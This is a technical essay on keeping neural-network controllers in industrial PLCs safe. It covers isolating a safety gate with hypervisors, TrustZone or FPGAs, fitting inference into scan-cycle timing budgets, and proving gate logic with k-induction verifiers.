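A hypervisor divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A type-1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware and is usually much smaller than a general-purpose operating system, so there is less code to check. *Cloud-Fog Automation* (2025) distinguishes dynamic hypervisors, which allocate processors and memory as needed, from static ones, which assign each virtual machine fixed hardware. A static hypervisor suits a gate better because the gate always has the same processor core available. *Cloud-Fog Automation* also reports that virtual PLCs matched the speed of physical ones in experiments, but that their network software could cause random delays.

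Nesti and colleagues used a static arrangement to run a neural network under Linux, which they treat as untrustworthy. The safe partition reads the sensors, runs the safety monitor and the fallback controller, and drives the actuators. The network's partition receives measurements and returns proposed commands through channels that the hypervisor controls.

The first test used an inverted pendulum in which a motor swings the arm that carries the rod. Linux and the neural network ran on three of the chip's four main cores, and a small real-time operating system ran the safe partition on the fourth. The network had 769 parameters and was trained in simulation. Every 4 ms, the safe partition sent the network the measured state and read its latest command. Every 2 ms, the monitor checked whether the pendulum was still in the recoverable set and whether the network was still sending fresh commands.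 If either check failed, the fallback took over and kept control until the pendulum was close to upright again.

In 10,000 samples, the time from sending a measurement to receiving a command ranged from 289 to 3,976 µs, against a deadline of 4,000 µs. Passing a message between partitions took only a few microseconds, so most of the variation probably came from Linux and the network's own software. The partitions let the monitor detect a late command and respond to it, but they did not ensure that the network met its deadline.

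When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard enough for the network to lose control, the fallback recovered it. However, their monitor checked only whether the pendulum was currently in the recoverable set, while the Simplex guarantee requires predicting whether it would still be there after the next command. They omitted this prediction because time was short and their estimate of the set was cautious, and they report that the omission never caused a failure in extensive experiments.

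The second test used a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor with a 100 ms cycle. A laser scanner measured the distances to the walls. As an obstacle came closer, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one cycle. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an intruder in the network's partition. The rover swerved more, but the monitor limited its speed near the walls and it finished the course.

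The doubled commands arrived through the permitted channel, so they tested the monitor's rules more than the hypervisor's isolation. Nesti and colleagues report no test in which a program in the network's partition deliberately overloaded the memory that both partitions use. A hypervisor also cannot protect the gate from problems caused by complicated software in the gate's own partition. The rover's safe partition ran a reduced version of Linux without internet access, and ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software that the researchers say sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

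### A check in the processor's secure state

A trusted execution environment is a protected area built into a processor. In Arm's version, TrustZone, the processor switches between a secure and a non-secure state. Code in the non-secure state cannot reach memory or devices assigned to the secure state, and it can call secure code only through designated entry points. If the gate runs in the secure state and the learned controller in the non-secure state, they can share a processor without the gate relying on the controller's operating system. An engineer also has to assign the output hardware to the secure state so that the controller cannot bypass the gate.

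Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025), in *CyFence*, used TrustZone to protect a check on an anti-lock braking controller. In each cycle, secure code reads the sensors and stores the values, the main controller computes a command in the non-secure state, and secure code then checks the command and whether the controller met its deadline. If either check fails, a second controller takes over. The researchers kept the main controller out of the secure state because every program added there makes the trusted code harder to verify. They note that this would be a particular problem with a machine-learned controller, though theirs was conventional.

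The check concerns wheel slip, the amount by which a braking wheel skids. If λ is the slip and λ* is its target, the secure code expects

|λ(t) − λ*| ≤ e^(−ωξt),

where ω describes how quickly the control loop reacts and ξ how strongly it damps oscillations. The permitted error therefore shrinks as braking continues.

On a development board, switching between the states took 12 µs per cycle. The check took another 490 µs when the processor calculated the exponential, or 15 µs when it looked up stored values. The total was 502 or 27 µs in a 5 ms cycle. The larger total is a tenth of the cycle, although Longari and colleagues call both negligible. Isolation accounted for only 12 of the 502 µs.

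In simulation, the check detected tampering with the controller's settings, target or output after 0.18 to 0.88 seconds. With the most extreme change to the target, the car needed 90.68 m to slow from 35 to 5 m/s, compared with 62.87 m normally. With the check and the second controller, it needed 63.87 m.

Even the fastest detection came after about 35 control cycles, during which the faulty commands reached the brakes. That delay is acceptable for a car that loses one metre of braking distance, but it would make the check useless for the reversible motor, which a single scan can short-circuit. The check also misses deviations that stay inside the bounds, which Longari and colleagues consider harmless because the brakes still work properly within them. The formula assumes a linear controller, so it does not carry over directly to a neural network. An engineer could keep the same isolation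 but put a different gate in the secure state, such as the command rules or the recoverable-set check described earlier.

### An independent device in front of the actuators

S3A puts the gate and the fallback on an FPGA, a configurable chip, between an ordinary computer and an inverted pendulum. The sensors and the motor connect to the FPGA. The computer reads the measurements from the FPGA and writes back a proposed command, and the FPGA sends the motor either that command or the fallback's. Even an intruder with full control of the computer's operating system cannot drive the motor directly. Lanotte and colleagues' FPGA enforcers sit in a similar position in front of a PLC.

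Mohan and colleagues also used the device to detect altered software from its running time. The control program took between 4.8 and 5.4 µs per cycle, and it sent the FPGA a signal when it started and when it finished. If the interval fell outside 4.6 to 5.7 µs, the fallback took over. The check could catch a change of about 0.6 µs, and it responded within 5.7 µs. A plain Simplex gate, which watched only the pendulum, took five control cycles, or 100 ms, to react to a command meant to topple it. (A table in the paper gives 10 ms, but five cycles at the stated 50 Hz take 100 ms.)

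The timing check would only partly help with learned controllers. A fixed network should have a regular running time, so the check could reveal that someone had replaced it or that it had stalled. But like a watchdog, the check cannot detect a harmful command that arrives on time. S3A relies on the ordinary Simplex check of the plant's state for such commands.

A physically separate gate can still be incorrect. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that the FPGA's design must be free of errors and that nobody should be able to reconfigure it while the plant runs. But because the FPGA only has to keep the plant safe, engineers can leave it unchanged when they change the main controller, as with Lanotte and colleagues' enforcers.

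### Delays through shared hardware

A module that cannot write to the gate's memory can still slow the gate down. Processor cores often share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose the gate's data is in a 2 MB shared cache and a network on another core reads 5 MB of weights. The weights push the gate's data out, and the gate must fetch it again from the slower main memory, where its requests may have to wait behind the network's. Separate address spaces do not prevent this. *SP-IMPact* describes the same problem with static partitions, which isolate memory effectively but leave timing open to interference.

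S3A's computer had this problem even though the researchers turned off the neighbouring processor core and disabled interrupts during the control task. Background programs occasionally displaced the task's data from the cache, which added 500 to 900 processor cycles to a normal time of at least 13,070. The first few runs, before the cache had filled, took about 17,000 cycles. Other devices on the connection between the computer and the FPGA caused larger delays, which disappeared when the researchers stopped using that connection. So although a separate gate runs on its own schedule, messages to it can still arrive late.

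Isolation can reduce such delays substantially. *Jiao* (2026) reports tests on a robot arm with a control cycle of about 1 ms. The worst deviation from the intended cycle length was 321.5 µs (nearly a third of a cycle) without isolation and 32.8 µs with it. The share of cycles that deviated by more than 50 µs fell from 2.04% to zero. The tests covered only one kind of workload, so they do not set an upper limit on the delay for a gate that runs beside a large neural network.

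Accelerators have the same weakness. *PairSight* (2026) measured neural networks running side by side on a partitioned graphics processor. Each network had its own processing units and nearest cache, but they still shared a larger cache, the memory channels and the connections between them. Steps that mainly did arithmetic hardly slowed down, but some that mainly moved data took more than twice as long, depending on what ran beside them. If several PLCs share one inference server, starting to use a model on one plant line could therefore delay the answers to another. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) deals with interference through the IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory a device may reach. Hardware that isolates memory can therefore also let one workload delay another.

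The main remedy is to divide the shared hardware into fixed portions. Cache partitioning reserves part of the cache for each core or virtual machine. Bandwidth regulation limits how many memory accesses each can make in a given period, so the network has to pause once it reaches its limit. Nesti and colleagues' hypervisor provides both. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) applies such limits to individual cache banks.

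Smaller portions make a program slower but more predictable. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) defines the slowdown of a task as

C(b, k) / C(B, K),

where C is its worst-case execution time, b and k are its portions of memory bandwidth and cache, and B and K are the full amounts. If a gate needs at most 0.5 ms with the whole machine to itself and 0.8 ms with its reserved portions, the slowdown is 1.6. The engineer then allows 0.8 ms in every scan and no longer has to know what the network is doing.

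Hardware does not always provide the separation it is configured for. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) notes that cache partitioning in RDT, Intel's set of features for managing shared hardware, is not always effective in practice. It also describes ordinary main memory as poorly suited to real-time guarantees. An engineer therefore has to measure a partition's effect on the actual chip.

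Another remedy is to run the network and the gate in turn. If the network always finishes, or the runtime stops it, before the gate starts, the two do not compete for memory at the same time. The gate may still start with an empty cache. The engineer also has to make sure that any accelerator work or data transfers the network started have stopped, because ending the network's program on the main processor may not stop them.

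How much a delay matters depends on the gate and the plant. If a 27 µs check takes twice as long, it still uses only about 0.5% of a 10 ms scan. A gate that spends 6 ms simulating the plant would overrun the scan if its time doubled. In the tank with the slow valve, where the level rises by at most 20 mm/s, an extra millisecond adds at most 0.02 mm to the level. Interference is therefore a weak argument against sharing a computer when the gate is simple and the process is slow, but a serious one for fast machines and for gates that predict many steps ahead.

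### Faults that isolation does not contain

All the software methods depend on the layer that enforces them. Seidler and colleagues assume that their WebAssembly runtime is correct, so they let it run inside the kernel. An error in its memory checks could give the module access to the whole controller. Putting the runtime in its own process adds a second barrier, but their measurements show that this is slower. A hypervisor has less code than Linux, but a fault in it or a failure of the chip or its power supply affects every partition. A separate device with its own power supply could survive such a failure and move the actuators to a safe position.

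Sharing drivers can undo the isolation between the module and the gate. For example, a malformed message from the module may crash a shared network driver and leave the gate without its sensor readings. Nesti and colleagues avoided this on the rover by giving each partition its own network and USB ports. They found this much harder than on the pendulum, because they had to connect a scanner, a camera, the motors and the internet through the ports available.

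Anyone who can load a new program onto the PLC, including maintenance staff, can replace a gate that runs on it, by mistake or on purpose. Isolating running programs from each other does not prevent this. López-Morales and colleagues describe the engineering station as a general-purpose computer that engineers use to write control programs and load them onto the PLC. Plants need separate permission for changing the gate, and a record of which version is installed. Moving the gate to a separate device helps only if the same station cannot reprogram that device.

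Even when everything else works, a module that writes its proposals to shared memory and keeps running on another core might change a command after the gate has approved it. The gate should first copy the proposal into its own memory, then check and send that copy.

Harmful commands can also arrive through the intended channel. Isolation ensures that the gate checks every command, but the gate's rules determine which ones reach the plant. Mohan and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged motors by running them far too fast and then far too slowly. Even a perfectly isolated gate would have let those commands through if it had no rule about motor speed.

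### Evidence that would settle the choice

The published tests used development boards, a desktop computer, pendulums, a rover and simulated brakes. An engineer choosing between one computer and two needs measurements from the industrial controller that will run the plant. The most useful test would run the real gate beside programs that overload the shared cache, main memory, device connections and any accelerator, first one at a time and then several at once, since the delays may add up in unexpected ways. The most useful result would be the gate's longest running time, with and without the remedies, because a good average can hide a scan in which the gate finished too late. Measurements cannot show that no slower case exists, so the engineer would also need a margin or an analysis of the hardware.

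These studies also lack an independent assessment of the isolation layer. Outside specialists would have to examine a specific version of the runtime or hypervisor, along with its settings and the drivers the plant uses, and try to break the separation. An assessment of the hypervisor alone would not cover a partition that an integrator had given access to the wrong output card.

A shared computer would be reasonable for many slow processes if the measured delay fits within the time left in the scan and the assessors can establish what the isolation depends on, particularly where an independent safety system already guards against injury. If either condition fails, the gate should move to its own hardware. Until a particular controller has been shown to meet both, a separate device is the safer choice wherever one missed check could wreck equipment or hurt someone.

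## Whether a learned controller can answer in time

Isolating a slow network can keep it from corrupting the gate but cannot make it faster. The plant needs fresh outputs every scan, and the network has only part of the scan to compute them.

### The cycle budget

If the network runs inside the scan, the controller has to fit four jobs into a cycle of length T:

t_in + C_net + C_gate + t_out ≤ T.

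Here t_in and t_out are the times to copy the inputs and outputs. C_net is the time for inference, which means running the trained network once. C_gate is the time to run the check, including calculating the fallback's command in case the gate has to use it. Any other control code and the housekeeping also use part of T.

Suppose the cycle is 10 ms, the other code and housekeeping take 2 ms, the two copies take 0.5 ms each and the gate takes 1 ms. That leaves 6 ms for the network. If a network averages 4 ms but occasionally takes 9 ms, the scan will overrun by 3 ms on those occasions.

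Even rare overruns matter at this scan rate. A 10 ms cycle runs 8.64 million times a day, so an overrun that happens once in a million scans happens about nine times a day. The 99th percentile, the time that 99% of runs stay within, is of little use here because the remaining 1% amounts to one scan every second.

The budget therefore needs an upper bound for each term. For the network, this is its worst-case execution time, the longest it could take on the given hardware. The longest time observed in testing is only a lower bound on that figure. *Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) explains that a tester cannot assume that the runs included the slowest input or started from the slowest processor state. The input matters less for a typical control network, which does nearly the same arithmetic every time, but the processor's state still matters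 because a run takes longer when the weights have to come from main memory instead of the cache.

After 20,000 scans without an overrun, the network could still overrun as often as once in 6,700 scans, or about once a minute in a 10 ms cycle. As with plant incidents, it would take about three years of testing without an overrun to show, with 95% confidence, that overruns happen less than once a year.

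### Networks written in PLC code

The most direct way to put a network inside the scan is to write it in the PLC's own programming language. Zamora-Arranz, Garcia-Bringas and colleagues (2026) did this on a Siemens S7-1516 in *Leveraging programmable logic controllers for machine learning applications in industrial setups*. Their network had three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, so each answer needed only 12 multiplications. A batch of 100 answers took 3.1 ms with Siemens' standard matrix functions and 2.2 ms with the researchers' own, or 31 and 22 µs per answer. These are averages, so the time taken by the slowest answer is unknown.

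Their tests of matrix multiplication give a rough idea of how larger networks would perform. Multiplying two 72 × 72 matrices takes 373,248 multiplications, and the PLC needed between 91 and 340 ms, depending on how they wrote the code, or 0.24 to 0.91 µs per multiplication. A network with 12 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output needs 4,928 multiplications, so it would take roughly 1.2 to 4.5 ms. It would fit the 6 ms allowance in the example above, though the slowest code would leave only about 1.5 ms to spare.

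An earlier project, *ICSML* (Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos, 2022), found a similar speed on another manufacturer's hardware. It provides a library for running neural networks in Structured Text, one of the standard PLC languages. On a WAGO controller with a 600 MHz processor, each additional layer of 64 neurons took about 1.1 ms, so ten layers would fill a 10 ms cycle. TensorFlow Lite, an ordinary inference program, ran the same network about 29 times faster on a similar small computer. Much of that gap comes from the PLC language and its conservative compiler, and part comes from the measuring tool, which roughly doubled the library's running time.

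Doumanidis and colleagues also tried to save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Skipping zero weights keeps the running time consistent, because the weights are fixed and every run skips the same ones, but skipping zero inputs makes the running time depend on the measurements. A network could then pass every timing test while the process is steady and slow down during a disturbance, when many readings move away from zero at once.

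### A tokamak's 1 ms cycle

Faster hardware makes much shorter cycles possible. EXL-50U is a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Its control system runs on a 1 ms cycle and, like a PLC, reads measurements, computes and then sends commands. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a network trained by reinforcement learning to set the voltages of most of the tokamak's coils. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It receives the errors in the plasma's current and position, and returns six voltages.

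Inference took 0.056 ms on average and 0.064 ms at the 99th percentile, but the slowest run took 0.413 ms, about seven times the mean. All of these fit into 1 ms. But if the other work had left only 0.3 ms for the network, the slowest run would have missed the deadline, and an engineer who looked only at the mean and the 99th percentile would not have expected it.

The network controlled the plasma for up to 650 ms, or 650 cycles, at a time. A delay that occurs once in 10,000 cycles would appear in about one in 15 runs of that length, but every ten seconds in a plant that ran the same cycle continuously.

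The network was also too slow to control the coils that stop the plasma from drifting up or down. These coils need an even shorter control cycle, so Guo and colleagues used a conventional PID controller for them, which calculates its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. They also state that protecting the machine requires a fallback PID controller and an interlock.

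Some control loops run even faster. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, cites learned controllers that answer within microseconds on dedicated hardware. For small networks, rare slow runs are therefore more of a problem than the usual speed.

### Where the slow runs come from

Much of the variation comes from the software around the network. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) tested networks for fusion control at 1,000 cycles a second. When four other busy programs shared the processor core, one network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Moving the network's arithmetic to a powerful graphics processor only reduced the misses to 18,937, because a program on the busy core still had to start each run. Giving the network's program real-time priority, so that the operating system ran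 it ahead of the others, solved the problem.

In the same tests, one network took 89 µs when it ran 1,000 times a second but 228 µs when it ran 400 times a second, because the core slowed down when it was lightly loaded. An engineer who measures a network in a tight loop on a test bench may therefore record a shorter time than the network will take in the plant.

Priority does not remove every delay. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) ran EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network, on a graphics processor and started each run from a program that had its own reserved processor core. One run took 98 ms because of a rare stall on the ordinary processor. No such stalls appeared when the graphics processor started the runs itself. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) measured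 inference with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained networks, both alone and alongside a program that put a light load on the memory.

| Measurement | Typical run (ms) | Slowest run (ms) | Slowest ÷ typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXL-50U controller, Guo and colleagues | 0.056 (mean) | 0.413 | 7 |
| TensorRT, no added load, *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability* | 1.228 (mean) | 3.924 | 3 |
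| TensorRT, light memory load, *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability* | 1.469 (mean) | 6.790 | 5 |
| EfficientNet-B0, *GPU-resident Execution* | 0.832 (median) | 97.99 | 118 |

The memory load raised the mean time by 20% and the slowest time by 73%. Some of the increase in the slowest time may be due to chance, because the loaded test had four times as many runs and so was more likely to include a slow one. The ratio of the slowest time to the mean ranges from 3 to 118, so no general rule, such as allowing ten times the mean, would be safe.

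### Inside the scan or beside it

An engineer can respond to this uncertainty by running the network inside the scan with a generous time allowance. The network then works on the newest inputs, and its command reaches the plant in the same scan. But the gate runs after the network, so a late network also delays the check that should protect the plant. Meanwhile, the outputs keep their old values. On a Siemens controller with the default watchdog, this could last 300 ms.

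A timer that stops the network makes this design much safer, but it must have a higher priority than the network. In the 10 ms example, the timer would stop inference after 6 ms, and the gate would then use the fallback's command. The engineer then needs proven time bounds only for the stopping mechanism, the gate and the copying, which are all much simpler than the network. An instruction budget, such as the one described for WebAssembly modules, can also stop the network.

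The alternative is to run the network outside the scan, in a slower task or on another processor. The gate still runs on time in every scan, even if the network is late, and uses fresh inputs to check the last command the network delivered.

Audio software has the same problem and a similar solution, though a late answer does less harm there than in a plant. A program that processes live sound must deliver each block of samples before a deadline, or the listener hears a gap. *ANIRA* (2025) tested common inference programs and found that none was entirely safe to run under such a deadline, so it runs inference in separate threads, outside the time-critical function.

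A PLC with one processor can also spread the network's computation over several scans. Zamora-Arranz and colleagues did this for training, which takes much longer than inference, by limiting the number of steps in each scan. The longest scan grew in proportion to that limit, so the engineer could choose a limit that suited the cycle. Doumanidis and colleagues divided inference the same way for a small network of the type used for images. With a 90 ms cycle, an answer took 13 scans, or 1.17 seconds, which would be too slow for many control tasks.

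### Fixed times for reading and publishing

If a network in a slower task publishes each command as soon as it finishes, the delay varies from one command to the next, and so does the plant's behaviour. Logical execution time removes this variation by having each task read its inputs at the start of a fixed period and publish its outputs at the end, even if it finishes earlier. The running time then has no effect on the plant, provided it never exceeds the period. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues introduced the idea in the early 2000s with Giotto, a programming language for control software.

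An ordinary scan already comes close to this. If scans start at fixed intervals and the controller writes each scan's outputs at the start of the next one, as the later Siemens manual describes, it writes every output exactly one cycle after reading the inputs for it.

Suppose the PLC has a 10 ms cycle and the network needs up to 35 ms, on a processor of its own. The shortest suitable period is four scans, or 40 ms:

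1. At 0 ms, the network receives a copy of the latched inputs.
2. It finishes by 35 ms, and the system holds the answer until 40 ms.
3. At 40 ms, the answer becomes the current command, and the network receives new inputs.
4. At 80 ms, the next answer replaces it.

The measurements the network used to compute the command are 40 ms old when it takes effect and 80 ms old just before the next command replaces it. In that time, a part on a conveyor moving at 1 m/s travels 40 to 80 mm. The level in the tank with the slow valve rises by at most 20 mm/s, so it rises no more than 1.6 mm.

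The age of the data also matters because feedback has to push at the right moment. The data are 60 ms old on average, which is negligible if the plant swings back and forth once every ten seconds. If it swings ten times a second, 60 ms is more than half a cycle, so a correction meant to damp the movement would arrive when the plant was already moving the other way and would reinforce the swing. Because the delay is regular, engineers can include it in the simulator and train the network to allow for it.

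More processors can shorten the delay but not remove it. If four copies of the network start one scan apart, a new answer arrives every 10 ms, and its data are 40 to 50 ms old. Each answer still takes four scans, so a faster network would be better.

### Letting old commands expire

The gate must check how old a command's data are. The PLC can number its scans and attach the number to the inputs it sends, and the network can return that number with its answer. The gate then rejects any command whose number is too far behind the current scan. In the example, a limit of eight scans lets every command that arrives on time stay in effect for its full 40 ms. If the next answer has not arrived after 80 ms, the old command expires and the fallback takes over.

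A longer expiry limit tolerates an occasional late answer but leaves an outdated command in force for longer. How much this matters depends on the gate. A gate that checks in every scan whether the fallback could still recover the plant will reject an outdated command once it becomes dangerous, so the expiry limit mainly protects product quality. A gate that checks only range and rate limits would go on approving "valve 60% open" until the tank overflowed. The expiry limit is then part of the protection, and the engineer has to derive it from how quickly the plant can become unsafe.

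An age limit does not replace the version numbers in the conveyor experiments, because a command only 45 ms old may be based on a state that an operator has since changed.

### When the answer does not come

Once the network has missed its deadline, the controller can hold the last output, switch to the fallback or stop the plant.

Holding the last output is the least disruptive response, and often the default, since actuators keep their last command until a new one arrives. It works when the right command changes little from scan to scan, as with a valve that has stayed near 40% all morning. It is dangerous when the last command was meant to be brief. If the inlet valve was fully open, the level in the tank rises 2 mm for every 100 ms scan the controller misses, so an engineer can allow for three missed scans by lowering the trigger by 6 mm. A press moving at 0.5 m/s travels 50 mm in the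 same 100 ms, and few presses have that much room.

Switching to the fallback is safer if the plant is still in the fallback's recoverable set. A gate guarantees this if it has enforced the condition in every scan, but not if it has checked only the commands. The switch can also jolt the plant. An idle PID controller may hold an accumulated error from hours ago and start with a very wrong command, so it should track the plant's measurements and the current outputs while it waits. Guo and colleagues smoothed the change in the other direction, from PID to network, over 10 ms. If the network misses one in every few deadlines, the two controllers will keep alternating, so these takeovers need the same minimum dwell time as others.

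Stopping suits a conveyor or a saw but is dangerous for the heat-producing reactor, or for any plant where stopping also switches off a cooling pump. Even where stopping is safe, nine overruns a day would cause nine stops, and staff would soon be tempted to lengthen the watchdog timeout until the stops ceased.

A plant can combine these responses. The gate might hold the command for one scan if that command still passes the check against the latest inputs, then switch to the fallback, and stop only if the fallback also fails. The engineer should choose the sequence for each actuator, because holding a fan's speed may be harmless, while holding a burner's fuel valve in position is not.

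### What latching costs

Latching adds its own delay, even when every answer arrives on time, which is why the tank's fallback had to allow for two cycles as well as the valve's closing time. With a cycle of T seconds, the trigger level is

2.0 − 0.02 × (2T + 2.5) = 1.95 − 0.04T metres.

With a 100 ms cycle, the trigger is at 1.946 m, as calculated earlier. Lengthening the cycle to 1 s to make room for a large network would lower the trigger to 1.91 m and take another 36 mm from the tank's usable height. If the same network runs beside a gate that keeps its 100 ms cycle, the trigger stays at 1.946 m. This is a strong reason to keep a slow network out of the scan.

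Latching also hides events that begin and end between two copies of the inputs. If a sensor gives a 4 ms pulse at a random moment and the controller copies its inputs every 10 ms, it has a 40% chance of catching the pulse. To be sure of being caught, the pulse must last longer than the longest interval between copies, which may be more than 10 ms when a scan runs late. A vibration that repeats every 10 ms looks constant, because the controller always samples it at the same point in its cycle and reads the same value.

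The network and the gate both miss any pulse that falls between copies, since they read the same latched copy. A network in a 40 ms task misses more, because it receives only every fourth copy and would catch the 4 ms pulse one time in ten. For a few important signals, an engineer can use a hardware interrupt or an input module that counts pulses or holds them until the next copy. The PLC can also give the slower network a summary, such as the highest pressure in the last four scans, but then engineers have to train the network on the same summary.

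### Bounds for real networks and chips

Running a network safely inside the scan without cutting it off depends on a tight, proven bound on its running time, meaning one close to the longest time the network really takes. To find a bound, an analysis program examines the compiled code together with a model of the processor and adds up the slowest possible steps. Neural networks suit this method because most have no loops of unpredictable length, but the processors are harder to analyze.

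*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) analysed a network for a small self-driving race car that needed a command every 100 ms. With fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places, the network was guaranteed to finish within 82.83 ms, leaving about 17 ms for the gate and the copying. The researchers could not guarantee the deadline with ordinary floating-point numbers because they could not predict the time of each operation accurately enough.

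Execution time has proved difficult to bound for larger networks and more complex chips. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), who worked on networks for aircraft, computed a bound for every layer of an image-recognition network. The bounds totalled 29 billion processor cycles, or 26.8 billion with the work divided among four cores. But their analysis program did not support their test chip, so they computed the bounds for a different processor and could not compare them with the measured times. They also did not study in detail how the cores delay one another, and assumed that an added margin would cover these delays. On the test chip, one layer was much slower in one of ten measurements than in the other nine, and a bound has to cover such slow runs.

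Timing is even harder to predict on accelerators. In *MultiVic*, Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) consider graphics processors and modern accelerators unpredictable because of how they schedule work and share memory. They designed a processor in which each core uses only its own local memory, and a separate core moves data in and out on a timetable fixed before the program runs. Only the main memory's response time still varies, so the timetable has to assume the slowest response. Over 100 runs of a large matrix multiplication, the running time varied very little, but they have not yet run a complete network on the design.

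The most useful evidence would be a proven bound and a longest observed time for the same network, compiled code and chip, with the other programs running as they would in the plant. If the bound were 3 ms and the longest observed time 2.5 ms, the scan could reserve 3 ms for the network. If the bound were 30 ms, the true worst case could be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 ms, and a 10 ms scan could not reserve enough time to cover the bound. For an accelerator, the bound would also need to cover the data transfers and the ordinary processor that starts each run, since the 98 ms stall arose there.

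Without an upper bound on the network's running time, an engineer can still use the network if a timer cuts it off or the gate runs independently of it. A run that takes too long then results in a lost command from the network, and the engineer can count the lost commands to judge whether the network is fast enough to be worth having.

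## What can be proved about the checks and about the network

A gate must reject bad commands as well as finish on time. Testing covers only the commands somebody thought to try, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Proving most industrial software correct would take too much work, but a gate is a short program and the scan cycle keeps its behaviour simple.

### One scan as one step

Latching the inputs greatly reduces the number of cases a proof has to cover. If a program reads the same switch 20 times in one scan and the switch can change between reads, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of readings. With a latched copy there are only two, all on or all off. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, can therefore treat a whole scan as one step of a state machine.

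Because the verifier lets the inputs take any value in any scan, an engineer can treat the network's proposals as extra inputs. The resulting proof holds for any network, including a retrained one or one that an intruder has installed, as long as the network can reach the outputs only through the gate.

For the reversible motor, p and q are the network's proposals to switch on forward and reverse, each 1 for on or 0 for off. The gate described earlier switches both contactors off when p and q are both 1. It has no memory, so checking the four combinations of p and q is enough to prove that it never sends both on commands at once, whereas a gate with memory takes more work to check.

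### Proof by k-induction

Suppose that the gate instead repeats the last pair of commands it approved whenever the network proposes both directions. Suppose also that the PLC writes its outputs at the start of the next scan, as some Siemens controllers do. Write (Aₙ, Bₙ) for the pair that the gate approves in scan n, and (Fₙ, Rₙ) for the forward and reverse outputs in that scan. Then

(Aₙ, Bₙ) = (Aₙ₋₁, Bₙ₋₁) if pₙ = qₙ = 1, and (pₙ, qₙ) otherwise;

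(Fₙ, Rₙ) = (Aₙ₋₁, Bₙ₋₁).

The property to prove is that Fₙ and Rₙ are never both 1.

A verifier could start with everything off and check one scan after another, a method called bounded model checking. But 1,000 scans of 10 ms cover only ten seconds of operation. k-induction covers all future scans with two checks:

- Base case: the property holds in the first k scans after start-up.
- Inductive step: if the property holds in any k consecutive scans, it also holds in the next one.

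With k = 1, the inductive step fails because the verifier has to check every memory state in which the current outputs are acceptable. In one such state, both outputs are off but the stored pair is (1, 1), so both contactors would switch on in the next scan. The real gate can never reach that state, but one good scan is not enough to rule it out.

The proof succeeds with k = 2. The base case covers scans 1 and 2. Both outputs are off in scan 1. The outputs in scan 2 are the pair approved in scan 1, which is either the initial "both off" or a proposal with at most one direction on. For the inductive step, suppose the property holds in scans n and n + 1. The outputs in scan n + 1 are (Aₙ, Bₙ), so Aₙ and Bₙ are not both 1. In scan n + 1, the gate either approves that pair again or accepts a proposal with at most one direction on. The approved pair becomes the outputs of scan n + 2, so the property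 holds there too.

The argument does not depend on how the network chooses p and q. A longer memory can require a larger k. If the gate must keep reverse off for 500 scans after forward, the proof might need a k of about 500, unless the verifier also has a fact that links the gate's timer to the last time forward was on. Some verifiers can find such facts, called invariants, automatically.

### ESBMC-PLC+ and its benchmarks

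Dantas and colleagues built ESBMC-PLC+ to apply k-induction to PLC programs written as ladder diagrams or in Structured Text. PLCverif, which CERN has used since 2019, relies mainly on bounded checking, but it can also call the verifier nuXmv for proofs that cover all scans.

The researchers tested ESBMC-PLC+ on 18 conventional programs, none with a learned controller, and reported that it gave the expected verdict on all of them. They also translated four of the programs for nuXmv and compared the two tools' times. These are the results for the safe versions, with nuXmv in the mode that PLCverif uses.

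| Program | Timer variables | ESBMC-PLC+ (s) | nuXmv (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 0 | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Bottle filling | 2 | 0.042 | 85.7 |
| Lift | 2 | 0.185 | 86.0 |
| Traffic light | 8 | 0.187 | unfinished after 120 |

The difference comes from the timers. Each can hold 32,768 values, so two have about a billion combinations. In this mode nuXmv builds a representation of the reachable states, which grows quickly with the timers, whereas ESBMC-PLC+ handles all the values in a single formula. Four programs are a small sample, but at this speed an engineer could repeat the proof of a gate every time its code changed.

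Another of the 18 programs shows how much depends on the rules the engineer writes. It runs motor A, waits, then switches A off and B on. The verifier proved the first rule, that A and B never run together. In 118 ms it found a violation of the second rule, that B never runs while A is off. Together the two rules forbid B from ever running, because running B breaks the first rule if A is on and the second if A is off. The program was meant to start B, so the mistake is more likely in the second rule than in the program, although Dantas and colleagues call the violation a real safety defect.

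### When a verifier mistranslates the program

A verifier first translates a PLC program into its own internal language, and its proof applies only to the translation. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) report in *ESBMC-GraphPLC* that an earlier version of their tool accepted ladder diagrams stored in a graphical format but translated them into a program that did nothing. A rule such as "the pump runs only when the pool is low" then held because the pump never ran, and the tool reported the program safe.

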